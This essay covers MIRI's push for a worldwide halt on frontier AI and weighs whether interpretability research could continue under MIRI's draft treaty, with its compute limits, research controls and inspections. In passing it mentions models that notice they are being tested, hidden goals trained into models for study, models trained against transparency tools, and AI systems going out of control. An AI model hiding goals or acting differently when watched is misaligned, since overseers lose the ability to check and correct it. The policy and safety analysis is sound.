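Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out its new communications strategy in May 2024. The aim was to "Shut it Down", by which she meant shutting down frontier AI development worldwide. She feared that ordinary negotiation would reduce any law to a weak compromise. She thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they really understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

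Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She replied that other organisations were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was trying to manipulate them, and that only the full message would persuade anyone to take such drastic measures. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations as a result.

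MIRI's main audience was policymakers and the advisers they trust, especially people with national security experience. It also wanted to reach ordinary voters. Duleba hoped to keep technical readers' attention too, because they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

The first comment on her post did so. The commenter put the chance of extinction from AI in this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%, and thought it premature to close down a whole field based on informal arguments and analogies. The commenter was particularly frustrated that MIRI made so few predictions about the period before the catastrophe. Someone replied that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Another participant pointed out that those scientists also make predictions about 2040 and 2070, and that a theory of AI should likewise imply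 something about the years before the catastrophe.

That criticism became more serious once MIRI changed its aims. When MIRI was a research institute, a mistaken theory would mostly have wasted its own time and its donors' money, but a worldwide ban based on one would deprive everyone of whatever good the technology could do. MIRI accepts that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, but it thinks extinction would be far worse.

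### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Duleba had planned a short book for general readers and a longer online reference. These appeared in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped the book would rally enough decision-makers and ordinary people to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence.

Before the book was published, MIRI wrote in *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that it was surprised by how many people would publicly support a book with that title. Supporters included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both named it among the best books of the year.

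Reviewers were less united. Kraus found the book vivid but thought its central thesis unproven. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk* magazine, called it more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She complained that Yudkowsky had formed his views when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, then reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which work completely differently. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on how people would build AI, only on how powerful it would be and how precisely anyone could set its goals. The employee added that using networks nobody understands only made the problem worse.

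MIRI said it was too early to be confident about the book's effect. Its staff found their conversations with policymakers more productive than a year before, and several members of Congress told them that the book had influenced their thinking. Those comments may have been politeness, but Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and referred to the book the next month when he announced that he was working on legislation to keep AI under control.

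### Money, staff and politics in 2026

At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its campaign. It found out a year later, when its first fundraiser since 2019 raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching funds. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money before matching.

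Much larger gifts followed. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Moskovitz is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, so at least one important backer of the old research was willing to support the new work. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, but its total spending has changed much less. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, a little less than in 2020, and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026.

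MIRI used some of the money to hire, and by March 2026 its communications team had grown from five people to thirteen, according to its newsletter (MIRI, 2026). That summer, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would stay for the argument about extinction. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. MIRI had said in 2024 that it would not invest in protests, but it now advertised marches in San Francisco, and Soares planned to speak at one.

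Yudkowsky and Soares also helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders called in September 2026 for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and said his legislation would direct the US government to seek the same worldwide. His proposal is very close to what MIRI wants, but other people were also briefing him, and one senator's proposal is far from an agreement between governments. By the autumn, MIRI wrote that a global conversation had begun. It cited a resignation from Anthropic, several incidents in which AI systems went out of control, and calls from heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

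Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. This resembles the off switch that Bourgon asked for in January 2024. MIRI urged its supporters to contact their politicians while the statement was in the news. But Anthropic wanted the option partly so that alignment research could keep up, and Soares had argued against that kind of pause in October 2023.

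## Would interpretability research continue under the halt MIRI wants?

Interpretability research would probably continue under the halt MIRI wants, but a regulator would decide how much and on what terms. MIRI's draft agreement neither bans nor protects interpretability. It restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, and interpretability researchers often can't tell beforehand whether theirs would. Soares and Yudkowsky have another plan for ending the halt, which is to make people smarter and leave alignment to those people.

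### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, and the United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and set the detailed rules. The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

| Operations | Rule |
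|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the training, which may use only techniques on an official list |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the maximum. Governments would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴.

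Many interpretability experiments would not come near these limits. Someone who records a model's activations, or strengthens a feature while the model is running, isn't training anything. A sparse autoencoder does need training, and the draft defines AI so broadly that it may count. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a layer has 10,000 activations, and a researcher uses ten billion tokens to train an autoencoder with a million features. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters, so the training takes

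6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

or about an eighth of what she could do without approval. With ten million features, she would need the inspectors' permission.

The limits matter more for experiments that change a large model, such as training a hidden goal into it for other researchers to find. These experiments would still be legal if they used fewer than 10²³ operations. The Coalition Technical Body could also make exceptions for "safety evaluations" and other activities it considered safe, even above the main limit.

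### The rules on research

Article VIII of the draft restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification". This includes training methods that would "significantly increase" a general model's capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing power it needs. A Research Controls division would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning researchers could do it under supervision, or prohibited, meaning nobody could do, fund, teach or publish it.

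No article in the draft mentions interpretability. The draft explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but a study of how a general language model works doesn't clearly qualify. Such a study would be legal unless the division decided that it helped people build more powerful AI. If Soares is right that understanding improves capabilities first, the most successful projects would be the most likely to be restricted.

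An earlier version, the draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was stricter. Its Article VIII restricted any improvement to frontier training methods that made AI more capable or more efficient. That would probably have covered Hyena, a language-model design that drew partly on interpretability research and saved 20% of training compute. The November version might not cover Hyena, because a regulator might not consider a 20% saving dramatic. The earlier version also restricted research into any kind of AI other than machine learning, so it could have covered MIRI's own search for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent.

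MIRI has not settled the question since. In its *Summary* (2026), from May, MIRI keeps the same rules and expects the halt to give people time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds". In June, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) listed 28 ways to check that people were obeying research restrictions, but left open what to restrict. One of the team had already admitted in an online discussion that they had no good answers about the details of Article VIII.

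Under the agreement, according to Scher's list, researchers whose permitted work resembles restricted work might have to register their plans with the authorities and submit their results before publishing them. An AI might also read their code and flag anything suspicious. This group would probably include many interpretability researchers, especially those at AI companies. They could no longer develop such work in public code repositories, as they often do now. Scher expects automated reviews to be much faster than medical ethics boards' reviews, but accepts that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult.

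The hypothetical researcher who found out why a model misses terms in long contracts would be a hard case for the division. She might register a harmless study of a reading error and find a way to make AI agents better at following long plans. The division could hardly let her publish the explanation and keep the improvement secret, since anyone who understood the circuit would know what to change.

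### A licence to build something more capable

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that governments might first require years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. In October 2023, Soares described how researchers might earn that kind of trust.

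He imagined that the world had stopped AI progress and agreed to study existing systems until people could recover the algorithms and data structures inside them. Researchers could show that they understood a model by writing small programs by hand that did things only trained AI could do before, and by predicting the model's strange faults before anyone came across them. Several teams with these abilities would develop competing theories of how larger AI minds would work. A team could then ask for a licence to build a more capable system, but only if it understood its current one in full detail and could explain why it needed the extra capability and why this would not cause a catastrophe.

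Transluce's work on how models compare 9.9 and 9.11 would not pass this test, because people already knew that models got the comparison wrong. To pass, the researchers would have had to predict the mistake from what they saw inside the model. The test is demanding, but a regulator could apply it without understanding the theory behind a prediction, since anyone can check whether a predicted fault appears or a handwritten program works. Soares thought officials could plausibly apply the test, though he wasn't thrilled about relying on them.

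He did not expect them to get such clear evidence. One company might promise that its AIs would solve alignment for it, and another that its AIs would report one another for misbehaving. Nobody would offer the answer he thought was true, that people have no idea what is going on inside these systems and need to find out somewhere safe. The people most eager to race ahead would have money, power and status. A regulator who couldn't name the missing insight would also find it hard to keep refusing everyone.

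The draft agreement makes it easier to refuse a proposal to change the limits, because the United States and China can each veto it. If they can't agree that a change is safe, the limits stay. This protects well against one gullible regulator, but less well against two governments that both want the economic benefits of better AI, or against a scientific consensus that turns out to be wrong.

### Would anyone act on a warning?

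Researchers might use interpretability tools to discover that a particular model is dangerous long before they have a full theory. Soares doubted that this would help much unless people had already decided how to respond. In an online comment, he wrote that he knew of no workable plan for when dangerous capabilities arrived. He thought people might train the AI against their transparency tools or just carry on. At best, they would realize they were in deep trouble, slow down a great deal, and look for another way forward. He preferred to put hard limits on capabilities immediately and start developing other kinds of AI, even if these could not compete with the largest models.

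In his October essay, Soares gave an example of a warning sign that didn't make people stop. In science fiction, an AI's claim to be sentient is an obvious turning point, but when a real chatbot made the claim, people doubted it and went on as before. Soares thought they were right to doubt it, and he used the case to show that thresholds that look clear in stories are messy in practice. Signals from inside a model can be just as ambiguous, as with the feature for risky code in Claude Mythos Preview, so a company that didn't want to abandon an expensive model could choose the more comforting interpretation.

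The draft agreement is partly the kind of plan Soares found missing. Inspectors could ask for copies of a model during a monitored training run. If they found "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Coalition Technical Body could pause that run, or every run of the same kind. The draft does not define "worrisome", so people would still argue about what a feature or probe had shown, but the Body would already have the authority to pause training.

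Interpretability could make these inspections more reliable. Scher points out that current evaluations are not robust to models that notice they are being tested, and Anthropic has already used interpretability to make a model less aware of being tested. Still, the draft's main protection is a limit on computing power, which doesn't depend on what inspectors find. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training it.

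### Leaving alignment to smarter people

Even after a long halt, Soares and Yudkowsky would rather leave alignment to smarter people. Soares admits that uploading human brains is dangerous too, but he thinks those dangers are easier to overcome. One reader described their plan as a crash programme to make adults more intelligent, so that they could get alignment right on the first try before the international agreement broke down.

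MIRI's support for enhancing human intelligence follows from its other beliefs. If people at their current level of intelligence can't tell a real solution from a fake one, giving them more time may not help, but making them smarter might. Enhanced humans would presumably also start with human motives, which nobody yet knows how to give an AI. But the plan replaces one unsolved scientific problem with another, and a copied, sped-up and modified brain might not keep its original motives. Enhanced researchers would still have to understand any AI they built, so they would eventually need something like interpretability.

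The draft might even hinder uploading, which would probably need very detailed maps of the connections in the brain. Scher and colleagues mention connectomics, the field that makes such maps, as one that regulators could restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

### Could the halt stop the research needed to end it?

In an online discussion of the draft, one critic thought a ban on AI research would badly slow down alignment. Alignment researchers need time, but they also benefit from money, talent, computing power, and more capable AIs to study and use as assistants. The critic had taken part in war games of similar agreements, and the agreements often broke down. If the halt might not last, it matters how much researchers learn each year. The critic considered it a major flaw that MIRI's plan included no effort to speed up ordinary safety research.

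The critic preferred a rival proposal called Plan A, in which AI development continues slowly under international control. Its main rule, according to the post *total research transparency would be nice*, is that countries let one another see all their AI research. If one country objects to something, they discuss it and perhaps ban it. Interpretability would then be legal by default, and governments could judge actual results instead of guessing what a project might find. The disadvantage is that every country would also see the findings that made AI more powerful.

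Another participant thought that, under MIRI's agreement, a group of safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it. The body could have independent experts check the request and then build a data centre for the group. The draft's provision for exceptions would allow something like this, but the process would take time, and the body could refuse.

Scher and colleagues argue against using smarter AI to do the research. They doubt that the first AGIs could solve alignment quickly, or that people could trust or control them. More capable systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. This is a reasonable argument against building better assistants, but it doesn't explain why the draft doesn't explicitly protect research on existing models. MIRI could add that protection without allowing anyone to train a new model.

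A halt might also help interpretability by freeing people to work on it. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and MIRI wants to pay former AI developers to move into safer research. If MIRI's researchers are right that capabilities research has about a thousand times as many people as interpretability, and one in a hundred capabilities researchers switched, interpretability would become eleven times as large. Regulators would have to watch the newcomers closely, because few people would know more about how to build a powerful model.

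### Findings that help someone break the halt

Soares thought a halt would work only if people did not use what they learned during it to build the thing they were trying to avoid. He wanted to "make AI a science again" only if somebody could stop them from doing so.

Findings that make training more efficient pose the greatest risk to limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third each year, and that the Transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2. If an interpretability finding cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could match the largest legal model in about 73 days instead of two years. They might also be able to test the finding in secret, since about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight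 H100s to develop. But other important improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs, which are easier to detect.

MIRI's answer is to control who learns about such findings and who has chips. Its rules against sharing prohibited research would still apply to people who moved to a country outside the agreement. MIRI expects that a hostile country with little computing power would need many years of research to compensate. A leaked interpretability finding could save that country some of those years, so regulators would have good reason to keep it secret. The result would be rather like the closed research community Soares wanted in 2023, except that inspectors would enforce its promises.

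However, the draft requires the Coalition Technical Body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A dangerous finding would therefore reach the two governments best able to use it. A country that withdrew would have to give notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters within twelve months, but it would keep what it had learned. Secrecy would also make Soares's licensing system harder to run, because the competing teams need to examine one another's theories.

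### Only older models to study

The halt would also deprive researchers of newer models. One reader of the draft noted that the largest training runs already used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the proposed maximum. Researchers could keep studying the large models that existed when the agreement began, but perhaps not all of them. Scher considers letting chips run only approved models that can't do restricted research. Under that rule, if the best existing models are good at AI research, interpretability researchers might lose access to the models they most want to understand.

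Plan A's supporters would keep building more capable models for as long as people could control them, partly so that alignment researchers could experiment on them. If MIRI is right that some alignment problems don't appear in weak AI, researchers under the halt could study the old models for decades without seeing problems they need to solve. Exceptions for larger training runs could reveal some of these problems, but would also bring back some of the risk the halt is supposed to prevent.

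The shortage might not matter much in the early years of a halt, because researchers still have so much to explain in existing large models.
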